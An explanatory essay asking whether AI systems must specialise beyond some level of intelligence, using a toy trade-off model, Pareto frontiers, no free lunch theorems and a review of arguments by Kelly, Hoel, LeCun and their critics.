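# Is there a level of intelligence beyond which systems must specialise?

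## What exactly is being claimed?

Some writers argue that, past some level of capability, a system can improve one ability only by weakening another. Very capable systems would therefore be specialists, excellent at a few things and ordinary or poor at the rest. The writer Kevin Kelly and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have each defended a version of this idea about artificial intelligence (AI). Biologists have studied similar trade-offs in animals for decades, and psychologists have looked for them in people.

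The question matters for AI because the leading systems are general-purpose. A single trained model writes software, solves mathematical problems and describes photographs, and many forecasters assume that its successors will each surpass people at all of these tasks. If systems must specialise beyond some level of intelligence, those forecasts need correcting. But "must specialise" can mean several things, from near-truisms to very strong claims, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

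### Abilities, resources and the frontier

A *dimension* is one ability that researchers can measure separately, such as mathematics, coding, vision or persuasion. There is no agreed list of dimensions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full breadth of human ability.) A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms, and the set of scores would be its cognitive profile. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also lists ten dimensions, but includes mathematics and speed as separate ones. The choice of dimensions matters because a broad one can hide a trade-off between narrower skills. If a model gets better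 at algebra and worse at geometry, for example, its mathematics score may not change.

Resources are the data, memory, energy and, above all, *compute* (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model) that a system's builders can use. A *generalist* is a system built for many dimensions, and a *specialist* is one built with comparable resources for one dimension or a few. The resources must be comparable because a huge generalist will often beat a tiny specialist, and we learn little about specialisation from that.

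With fixed resources, only some ability profiles are possible. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for finding the best designs and applies it to animal bodies. The method starts with every possible design and removes any that another design outperforms at all tasks. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, and moving along it improves performance at some tasks but worsens it at others. The *capability frontier* is the Pareto front for abilities. It is the set of profiles, attainable with given resources, in which no ability can rise unless another falls.

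A system inside its frontier can improve at everything at once without extra resources, because its builders have not yet used every available improvement, such as better data or a better training method. Once it reaches the frontier, it can no longer do this. All-round progress is therefore weak evidence that trade-offs are absent. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, the total rose from 27% to 57%. Seven of the ten dimensions went up and three did not change (long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed). Systems inside their frontiers would produce this pattern, but so would a frontier that moved outwards as resources grew, and the scores alone do not show which happened.

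Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, draw that outward movement as a family of curves, each showing how much accuracy and generality designers can get at one level of hidden complexity. Their example is BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Bloomberg trained mainly on financial material. It did better than the older GPT-3 on financial tasks and worse on others. GPT-4, which OpenAI built with more parameters, data and compute, then beat BloombergGPT at finance while staying strong across general tests. The models also differ in method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resources. Still, it shows that a specialist's lead over one generalist may not hold against the next, larger one, and the threshold claim is about the frontier as resources keep growing.

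### A toy model

A made-up example helps to pin down the options. Take a system with two skills and a budget $B$. Its builders can spend on a shared core $h$, which helps both skills equally, or on private training $p_1$ and $p_2$, each of which helps one skill only, so that $B = h + p_1 + p_2$. The core might be something like reading comprehension, while private training might go on chess openings or irregular French verbs. The core is useful only up to a limit $K$, here 60. Private training in one skill may also damage the other, at a rate $c$, the interference:

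$$\text{skill 1} = \min(h, K) + p_1 - c \times p_2$$

$$\text{skill 2} = \min(h, K) + p_2 - c \times p_1$$

The term $\min(h, K)$ is the smaller of the two numbers, so core spending beyond 60 has no effect.

With no interference ($c = 0$) and a budget of 40, the builders put everything into the core and get (40, 40), or 40 in each skill. Specialising would gain nothing, since even a builder who cared only about skill 1 could not get more than 40. A budget of 60 gives (60, 60) and uses up the shared core, so 60 is the threshold. A budget of 80 leaves 20 units that are useful only as private training. Splitting them evenly gives (70, 70), while spending them all on skill 1 gives (80, 60). Above the threshold, the frontier changes from a single point to a line, and the builders have to choose a point on it.

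Now let the interference vary.

| Budget | Interference *c* | Private training split evenly | Private training all on skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | (70, 70) | (80, 60) |
| 80 | 0.5 | (65, 65) | (80, 50) |
| 80 | 1 | (60, 60) | (80, 40) |
| 100 | 0 | (80, 80) | (100, 60) |
| 100 | 0.5 | (70, 70) | (100, 40) |
| 100 | 1 | (60, 60) | (100, 20) |

Below the threshold, 10 more units of budget raise both skills by 10. Above it, the same gain takes 20 units at $c = 0$ and 40 at $c = 0.5$, and no amount is enough at $c = 1$. If $c$ is greater than 1, an even split leaves both skills below 60, so builders who want a balanced system do best to leave the extra budget unspent.

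This gives two different claims. In the *weak form*, where $c$ is below 1, resources spent on one ability past the threshold are unavailable to the others, but all abilities can still rise if resources grow. In the *strict form*, where $c$ is 1 or more, no amount of added resources can raise all abilities together once the threshold is passed.

"Sacrifice" is ambiguous for the same reason. At $c = 0$, a builder who chooses (80, 60) over (70, 70) forgoes a 10-point gain in skill 2, which stays at 60, its level before the budget grew. At $c = 0.5$, the same choice lowers skill 2 from 60 to 50, but the builder could have avoided this decline with an even split. Under the strict form, the builder cannot avoid a decline, because raising one skill above 60 lowers the other below 60 by at least as many points.

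The *specialist premium* is how many times more compute a generalist needs to match a specialist in the specialist's own domain. In the toy model, where the budget represents compute, a specialist reaches 80 in its one skill with a budget of 80. To reach 80 in both skills, a generalist needs a budget of 100 when $c = 0$ (a premium of 1.25) and 140 when $c = 0.5$ (a premium of 1.75), while no budget is enough when $c = 1$.

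In machine learning, this sort of interference is called *negative transfer*, which means that training on one task worsens performance on another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, mentions two sources of it. Tasks may compete for capacity in the same parameters, or they may push those parameters in conflicting directions during training. *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* describes an ecological simulation with a comparable quantity, the "cost of generalism". At its baseline value, a microbe that divides its effort equally between two enzymes grows half as fast on each food as a specialist does. Raising the value slows the generalist further and favours specialists.

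The toy model is only an illustration. The limit of 60, the straight lines and the values of $c$ are invented, and real systems have far more than two skills. $K$ may not even be fixed, since a new training method might find more structure that two skills share, which would raise the threshold. The same caution applies to published models of this kind. *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation* (2025) compares generalist and specialist designs numerically, but one of its set-ups gives the generalist a starting overhead of 0.8 and the specialist 0.2, so part of the specialist's advantage there is assumed.

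### A threshold or a constant trade-off

A trade-off between abilities does not by itself imply a threshold. If $K$ and $c$ are both zero in the toy model, every unit the builders put into one skill is lost to the other, including the first. Biologists call this the Y-model, and *Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities* gives it as $X_1 + X_2 = Y$, where two traits draw on a common resource. The trade-off is the same at every value of $Y$. Evidence that two abilities compete for resources therefore supports something like the Y-model. To establish a threshold, someone would also have to show that the competition is absent, or at least milder, at lower levels of ability.

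*Developmental Dyslexia*, a paper that presents people with dyslexia as specialists in exploration, contains an explicit threshold claim about human minds. It relays a proposal that once humans had reached a certain proficiency, specialising was "the only efficient way" to get better at cognitive search (looking for information or solutions). This claim is much weaker than it first sounds, because there may be other, less efficient ways to improve, and the specialists are individuals within a cooperating group.

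A real trade-off can also be hard to see. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth, 2024) reports on burying beetles raising their larvae. If caring for a brood uses up resources that a beetle needs for its own survival, the parents that cared for longest should have died sooner, but they tended to live longer. The researchers' explanation is that some beetles had more resources to begin with, which masked any differences in how the beetles divided them. In the toy model too, both skills are higher in a richer system at (70, 70) than in one at (60, 60), even though at a fixed budget of 80 each point gained in one skill is a point lost in the other.

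Psychologists find a similar pattern in people. Scores on different ability tests all correlate positively, which is called the *positive manifold*, and a single statistical component, the *general factor*, accounts for most of the shared variation in scores. Neither finding rules out a trade-off by itself, because people too may differ in the size of the budget.

### What would have to specialise?

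The claim could be about a single trained model, about the parts inside a system, or about a population of systems.

*Internal specialisation* is division of labour among the parts of a system that remains general as a whole. Some AI models already do this, using a routing step to send each query to a subset of the parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as support for specialisation. Burnell and colleagues would test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules, and by that standard the same model is a generalist. One drawback, they admit, is that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the system.

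Having separate parts does not guarantee that they do different jobs, either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found that, in a small neural network with two modules, a highly modular structure was not sufficient for specialisation. Resource limits and the environment mattered too. The modules did not specialise when the two inputs tended to match, so that one could be predicted from the other.

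At the level of populations, Taylor, Fernandes and Wraight (2021), in *The Evolution of Complementary Cognition*, propose that individuals specialise in different ways of searching and that the species adapts through the group's combined search. Whether a mixture of specialists does better than identical generalists depends on the shape of the frontier, as *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* explains for bacteria that swim towards food. Some bacteria do better when food is near and others when it is far. Generalists do best if the frontier between the two abilities bulges outwards, but a mixed population does best if it sags inwards, because the average of two specialists then lies beyond anything a single bacterium can achieve. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* identifies a related condition, accelerating returns, in which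 each further step of specialisation brings a larger gain than the last. The toy model has neither feature. Its frontier is straight, and at $c = 0$ specialists at (80, 60) and (60, 80) average exactly (70, 70).

Unlike bacteria, AI developers can send each question to whichever system is best at answering it. Suppose that $c = 1$ and a firm has 160 units to allocate. One balanced system stays at (60, 60). Two systems with 80 units each, one for each skill, together reach 80 in both, although the firm has to build the shared core twice. So the strict form could be true of every individual model while a firm's systems together did more and more things well.

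### "Must" and "cheaper"

Goldfeder and colleagues write that AI "must embrace specialization", partly because a system that concentrates on a narrow task can typically make larger gains than one that also uses capacity and compute on unrelated tasks. If this is right, specialists have an advantage, but it doesn't follow that generalists stop improving, let alone that they have to get worse at one task to get better at another.

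Other arguments for specialising are explicitly about efficiency. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) says that general models use more energy and memory and respond more slowly, and proposes that developers maximise performance in a domain divided by a weighted sum of energy and money. On that measure, a small specialist can score higher than a general model even if it does the job slightly worse. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports that, in computer vision, small models trained for one particular environment outperformed general ones that took four times as much computation to run. But each new environment needs its own training run, so a specialist uses less computation overall only if it is run enough times. A specialist might therefore suit a company with one heavily used site but not a company with a thousand quiet ones, and neither company's choice would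 show a limit on what a general model can do.

The claim that systems must specialise is much harder to establish, and it is false under ideal conditions. A language model's excess loss is the amount by which its predictions fall short of the best possible ones. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a generalist with zero excess loss on an even mixture of tasks also has zero excess loss on each task, so no specialist can beat it at any of them. The theorem does not cover generalists with some excess loss, and only they could be forced to do worse at some tasks to do better at others.

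## Who has argued that AI must specialise, and how have critics replied?

Writers who think that real generalists are forced to choose between tasks have drawn on engineering, evolution and the scarcity of energy. Most of them were arguing about the larger question of whether a single AI could outclass people at everything. They tend to conflate the claim that no system can be the best at everything with the claim that no system can be better than people at everything. Much of the criticism distinguishes these two claims.

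### Kelly and the engineer's maxim

The best-known version comes from Kelly (2017), whose essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* is also on his blog, The Technium. Kelly lists five assumptions behind predictions of an AI takeover and opposes a "heresy" to each. Two of the heresies concern specialisation, and together they give this argument:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and no single scale ranks minds on all of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do.
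2. Everything that people make or nature evolves involves trade-offs, so no design can be the best on every dimension.
3. Minds are no exception.
4. Therefore a general-purpose mind can't do each thing as well as a system specialised for it, and no single AI will do everything that people do better than they do it.

Kelly's premises imply that a generalist will lose to specialists, but not that it will lose to people. Suppose people score 30 on both skills in the toy model. A generalist that scores 70 on both loses to specialists at (80, 60) and (60, 80) in their own skills, as the maxim requires, but it still beats people at both. For the comparison with people, Kelly relies on an analogy with industrial machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is true, but the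 reason may be commercial, since few customers need a crane that also grinds lenses.

Kelly adds that he sees no evidence that anyone could build a mind that maximises every kind of thinking. But he says people haven't yet invented enough kinds of minds to see their full range. If so, the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

In a short later post, *The Tradeoffs in AI*, Kelly says that an AI can optimise at most two of accuracy, creativity and speed at once. He also expects future systems to be better than today's at all three. This fits the weak form and contradicts the strict form, at least for these three qualities. Kelly gives no measurements, and he doesn't suggest that the tradeoff starts at some level of ability. Even a very weak system will make more mistakes when it has to answer quickly.

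Kelly also claims that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) had already parodied this objection in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which came out on 1 April 2017, shortly before Kelly's essay. The paper gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One is that nobody has defined "human-level largeness", which might mean height, weight, volume or some other measure, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. But a container ship is larger than a person on all of these measures, so people don't have to agree on a measure for one thing to be larger than another.

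However, a parody about size can't refute the engineer's maxim, because height, weight and volume tend to rise together, whereas Kelly thinks that abilities compete.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity. It grants that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but denies that AI must therefore stall close to the human range. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far more capable than chimpanzees. This comparison shows that a wide gap is possible even when intelligence has many dimensions, but not that another gap of that size exists above humans.

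The AGI Friday newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes that chimpanzees may still beat adult humans at a few things, but argues that this no longer matters because people can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the moon. Kenny Easwaran, who argued the other side while the post was being developed, expects AI systems to keep some glaring weaknesses however skilled they become. He thinks they will learn to work around many of these, as people do when they switch on the light in a dark room, but that a system attempting something very big will still run into tasks it does badly.

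Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a philosophical version of this prediction in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are so many possible goals that any formula for combining them into one score will have an equally plausible rival that ranks systems differently. They argue that AI is a "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman and subhuman performance in unfamiliar patterns. People will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours.

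Chilson and Schwitzgebel attribute the unevenness to limits in data and training and to the difference in architecture. Unlike Kelly, they don't say that one ability must fall for another to rise. In the toy model, a system that moved from (40, 20) to (90, 50) would stay uneven while both abilities improved, so an uneven profile alone is not evidence of a trade-off.

### Hoel's superorganism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel discussed Kelly's essay in a July 2017 piece, since updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He starts from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which an agent's intelligence is its performance summed over all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more. Hoel accepts that a superintelligence can be defined as an agent that scores extremely high on this measure, but argues that nobody could build one.

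Hoel argues by analogy, comparing minds to organisms and problems to environments. An organism that was fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such organism exists, and Hoel thinks none could, because a mutation that helps in one environment often, and perhaps always, hurts in others. He concludes that adapting a mind to some problems makes it worse at others, so no single mind can be the best at all of them. He calls this a "No Free Lunch principle", after a family of mathematical theorems about performance over all possible problems, though he says he doesn't want to rely on the theorems themselves.

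In places Hoel writes that improving a mind for its current problems will *necessarily* make it worse at others. Read literally, this goes beyond even the strict form, because it rules out all-round progress at any level of intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 outscoring GPT-4 without doing worse on any dimension that Hendrycks and colleagues measured. The principle can still hold if "others" includes every conceivable problem, such as Hoel's own example of picking out two pixels of the same colour on a television screen, but then the ability that gets worse may be one that nobody needs.

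Hoel also changes what he is arguing against. He first describes a superintelligence as something that would make people seem like children, or even ants. By the end, he is denying that any system could perform all functions perfectly. A mind could fall well short of perfection and still fit his first description.

As evidence from AI, Hoel cited the difficulty of getting a neural network trained on one task to do well on another, and research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a full selection of computer games. In his update, he concedes that individual agents can now do very well at several tasks without switching between separate modules. He expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible. If he is right about both, the trade-offs must become decisive somewhere above the human level,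 but he gives no reason for this in either the analogy or the update.

The blogger Kaura gave the fullest reply to Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* (2017). Kaura accepts that no system can optimise everything, but argues that people may be a very long way from the point where this matters. Many of our limits come from being animals. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brains use a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would misfire at random. Evolution also shaped the brain for reproduction and life in a group, where being likeable can help more than being right. A designer who cared only about reasoning could drop these requirements and gain a great deal without giving up anything useful. On this view, people are well inside the frontier for minds in general, even if they are near the frontier for brains.

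Kaura also counts only the abilities that help a system predict and influence the world, so a designer can improve these by giving up abilities that don't count. One reader's comment on The Intrinsic Perspective suggests that an AI could give up skill at throwing stones at mammoths in return for better stock-market predictions. This reply is reasonable, but a designer will eventually run out of irrelevant abilities to give up. Whether the system must then specialise depends on whether its useful abilities compete with one another.

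Software may also be able to change its trade-offs from task to task. If a better memory interferes with creativity, a person can't change the balance they have, but an AI might turn one module down while using the other. This would reduce the interference, $c$ in the toy model, because a skill that is switched off can't disrupt the one in use. But building and storing both modules would still take resources, so switching could defeat the strict form while leaving the weak form intact.

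Kaura thinks that human civilisation is a reasonable approximation to a superorganism. Tardigrades, which are hardy microscopic animals, may outlast us in a mass extinction, but people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, and tardigrades could hardly do the same to people. Hoel could fairly answer that a civilisation is a population of specialists, so it can succeed even if each individual mind is limited.

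One argument Kaura criticises is no longer in Hoel's essay. According to Kaura, the original version compared mental abilities to sliders, mostly linked so that raising one lowers another, and cited savants, people with one extraordinary skill alongside serious difficulties elsewhere. Kaura objects that abilities correlate positively in most people and that some savants function well in general. The correlation is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it looks, because differences in people's overall resources could hide one, as with the burying beetles.

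Hoel also predicts that specialists would outcompete any generalist. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), had already described such a case. It describes three types of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and measures a system's power by multiplying the three scores. Multiplication penalises a low score in any type, but the extreme specialist still wins if the profiles (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build, since their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The post also assumes that specialists combine badly, so that merging (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5), whose power is 2,205.

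The post makes clear that these numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the assumption that scoring 100 in one skill takes no more effort than scoring 10 in all three. If that were true, specialising would be the better use of effort, but generalists could still improve with more of it. The post's author remained convinced that general intelligence is possible and that we should worry about it most.

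### LeCun, Hassabis and the finite budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that any system has finite energy, so if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. A system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will therefore do better at them. They conclude that an AI able to do anything computable is not feasible.

That is hard to dispute, but few people expect an AI to do everything computable. For a long but finite list of tasks, such as everything that people do at work, each task's share of the energy is small but not zero. The same energy can also serve more than one task. In the toy model, each unit spent on the shared core helps both skills, and it could help a thousand. The argument from energy is strong when tasks have nothing in common, but it weakens as they share more.

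The paper makes a similar point about planning. In the worst case, finding a good sequence of actions soon becomes intractable, so an agent that handles only some situations can exploit their structure and avoid the hardest problems. But a generalist that handles only the situations people care about is also restricted, though less severely.

The more practical part of the argument relies on negative transfer and on AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at proteins unless it specialises internally, for instance by routing each task to a dedicated part of itself. But if such routing works, one system can excel at both, and the argument shows only that its parts must specialise. AlphaFold's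 success also can't settle the matter without a comparable generalist to measure it against.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate an objection from the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use growing compute tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. They agree with Sutton but say his lesson is about how much builders need to know about a field, not whether a system should focus on one. They argue that as compute grows, builders will need to know less about proteins to make a good protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The distinction is reasonable, but the size of the remaining benefit has to be measured, and the specialist premium is one way to express it.

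In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Its builders would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is a strikingly general goal for an argument in favour of specialisation. The system specialises after it has adapted to a task, and the paper doesn't require it to have mastered every human task at the same time. It could forget chess while learning chemistry and still qualify. The definition is therefore compatible with the strict form but doesn't depend on it, because a system that kept every skill it learned would also qualify.

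The paper also continues an argument that LeCun had started in public. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people only seem general to themselves, and that chess shows their limits because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

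Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently across all computable environments. Hassabis, by contrast, uses "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He also thought LeCun had overlooked how impressive it is that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

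Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, real brains have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots ..." Kelly similarly objected in 2017 that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and storage.

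The two sides are closer on specialisation than their tone suggests. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning. His point about Turing machines shows that one architecture could learn each of many things given enough time, but not that one finite system could hold them all at once, so it doesn't refute the weak form of the claim. The rejoinder that people can handle only a sliver of all possible problems doesn't establish the weak form either, because that could be true whether or not getting better at mathematics makes people worse at writing. Hassabis's remark about chess is more relevant to whether such skills trade off. If brains that evolved for foraging can also play chess and design aircraft, some of what they learned for one purpose must have been useful for others, and sharing of this kind delays a trade-off.

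### Where would the threshold be?

Almost all of these arguments, like the Y-model, describe a trade-off that holds at every level of intelligence, and they identify no threshold beyond which systems must specialise. Kelly's maxim covers all things "made or born", Hoel's principle applies to every adaptation, and simple systems have finite energy supplies, as highly intelligent ones do.

Kelly comes nearest to proposing such a threshold. He asks where the limit of intelligence lies, what evidence we have that the limit is not us, and whether it might be only a short distance above us. This suggests a ceiling on what any mind could achieve, which is different from a threshold for specialising, because a mind that reached the ceiling on every dimension at once would be a perfect generalist. To get a threshold claim from Kelly's question, one has to add his maxim and suppose that abilities start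 to compete seriously at about the human level.

Kelly argues that reason is probably finite because temperature, space, time and speed all are. Even if he is right, the limit could be far above human intelligence. The speed of light is a limit too, but it is about 30 million times a sprinter's speed, and people have built many machines that travel at speeds in between. As Kaura points out, Kelly otherwise relies on a lack of evidence for the opposing view. But we can't conclude that the limit is near human intelligence just because we don't know where it is.

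Some of Kelly's own examples count against a ceiling at the human level, at least for single abilities. He notes that calculators already surpass us at arithmetic and search engines at memory. People may still be close to the best attainable combination of abilities. Calculators are not evidence either way, because nobody tried to give them the other abilities.

Kelly reports one exchange that might seem to support him. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that ability rises one level at a time, with each level requiring exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity. Similarly, all-round gains in the toy model require more resources above its threshold. But resource requirements can also rise for reasons that affect every ability alike, without any competition between abilities. In his reply, Kurzweil also gave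 no reason for these requirements to jump at the human level, and he expected AI to match people by 2029.

The best support for a nearby limit comes from biological facts about birth canals, energy and neuron size, which Kaura uses against Kelly. These facts make it plausible that human brains are close to the limit of what brains can do. To extend this argument to AI, one would need to show that computers face equivalent constraints at a similar level, and neither Kelly nor Hoel tries to.

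A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* objected that general intelligence shows little sign of diminishing returns across the human range, up to the mathematician John von Neumann. It would be surprising, the commenter argued, if they set in just above him. The post's author replied that human abilities may correlate only because separate mental modules tend to be good or bad together, which need not be true of AI. Another commenter observed that a lot of chess grandmasters, mathematicians and composers have been crazy. These are anecdotes, and von Neumann is especially hard to generalise from because people remember him for being good at so many things.

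## Does mathematics rule out a system that is best at everything?

Mathematics does rule out a system that is best at literally everything, because for any program there are conceivable problems on which some other program does better. But nobody would ever pose most of these problems, and specialists fail at problems of this kind too. A theorem supports the claim that systems must specialise only if it limits abilities that people care about. It supports the claim that this happens beyond some level of intelligence only if it restricts less capable systems less.

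### Averages over every possible problem

Hoel named his principle after the no free lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, dealt with methods that learn from examples. Averaged over all possible problems, every such method is equally accurate on examples it has not yet seen. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a counterpart for search, in which a program tries points one at a time in the hope of finding a good one. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

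$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $f$ is a problem and $P$ is the probability that a method obtains the list of scores $d$ after trying $m$ different points. Any measure of success based on those scores therefore has the same average for both methods. A method that always climbs towards higher scores does no better, on average, than one that walks downhill or picks points at random.

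Both theorems give every possible problem the same weight, and a small example shows how much their conclusions depend on this. There are two inputs, A and B, each with a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees A's label and has to predict B's. There are four possible functions, or ways to label the pair. The table shows how three rules do on each function: copy A's label, reverse it, or always predict 0.

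| Label of A | Label of B | Copy | Reverse | Always 0 | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | 0.25 | 0.4 |

If the functions are weighted equally, every rule, however clever, is right half the time. Once the learner has seen A's label, two functions remain possible. One gives B a 0 and the other gives it a 1, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

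Now suppose that the two constant functions, which give both inputs the same label, have probability 0.4 each, and the other two have probability 0.1 each. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to these probabilities. Copying is now right 80% of the time and reversing 20%, while always predicting 0 is still right 50% of the time.

The real world is much more like the second case. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the image moves one pixel to the left. A learner that exploits regularities like this can do better than guessing on many tasks, and does worse only on tasks where the regularities fail.

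Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that equal weights are a tool for comparing methods, and that the theorems are not an argument for adopting them. He also points out that knowing the weights are unequal is not enough to choose a method. For example, if the 0.4s and 0.1s in the table were swapped, reversing would be right 80% of the time. His favourite illustration is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several learning methods on held-back data and keeps the one that did best. Averaged over all problems, keeping the worst one works equally well. Nobody would do this, but Wolpert says nobody has formalised the assumption that makes it a bad idea.

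This is a version of David Hume's question of how past experience can justify predictions, and it does not support the case for specialisation. A specialised protein-folding program also relies on new proteins resembling old ones, and it too does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible worlds.

Over the full set of problems, the theorems describe a strict trade-off, because the total is fixed and every gain must be offset by a loss. But the losses can all fall on bizarre problems, such as a world where cats turn into teapots when the camera moves. The trade-off also applies equally to the two-input learner and to a superintelligence, so there is no threshold. The theorems don't support the weak form either, because it is about resources, and Wolpert and Macready count only how many points a method tries, not how long it runs.

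### One design for many kinds of data

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces them. It makes precise the idea that some data have more pattern than others. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because at most one in 1,024 strings of any given length has a program that is shorter than the string by 11 bits or more.

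*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to prove its own no free lunch theorem. If someone picks the labels of a large enough dataset at random, almost certainly no classifier of limited size will do appreciably better than guessing. Weighting all problems equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on problems from which neither a specialist nor a generalist could learn anything.

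Goldblum and colleagues then tested real data and found that they don't look like this. Trained networks could encode the labels of most of the datasets in far fewer bits than random labels would need. The researchers also took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on these images. The networks still predicted well, even though they are built to detect local visual patterns, which the images lacked.

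Language models have shown a general bias towards simplicity. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and the bias was stronger in its largest version than in a much smaller one. Even untrained GPT-2 networks were biased towards simple repeating sequences.

Another experiment combined two image networks that engineers would usually choose between by hand. GoogLeNet, a small network, does well on small datasets and poorly on a large one, while the larger ViT-B/16 does the opposite. The researchers trained both and mixed their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. The mixture did well on both small and large datasets.

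These results undermine the idea that every field needs its own learning method, but they are weaker evidence about whether one trained system can do everything. Each table had its own network, so the experiment did not test whether a single network could hold what all of them had learned. The mixture also needs the compute and memory of both its parts, which is compatible with the weak form.

A program could even choose the method automatically. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 test examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. They admit that training 100 million models is impractical, but the calculation shows that a general system could consist of a program that finds a suitable specialist for each task, and so be specialised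 internally.

### What does breadth cost?

In symbols, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, the one that Hoel started from, gives an agent $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is now the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer counts for 1,024 times less. Because the weights are unequal, some agents score higher than others despite the no free lunch theorems. But the measure is a single total, and an agent can raise it by gaining in simple environments while losing in complicated ones. A rising score therefore neither reveals a trade-off nor excludes one.

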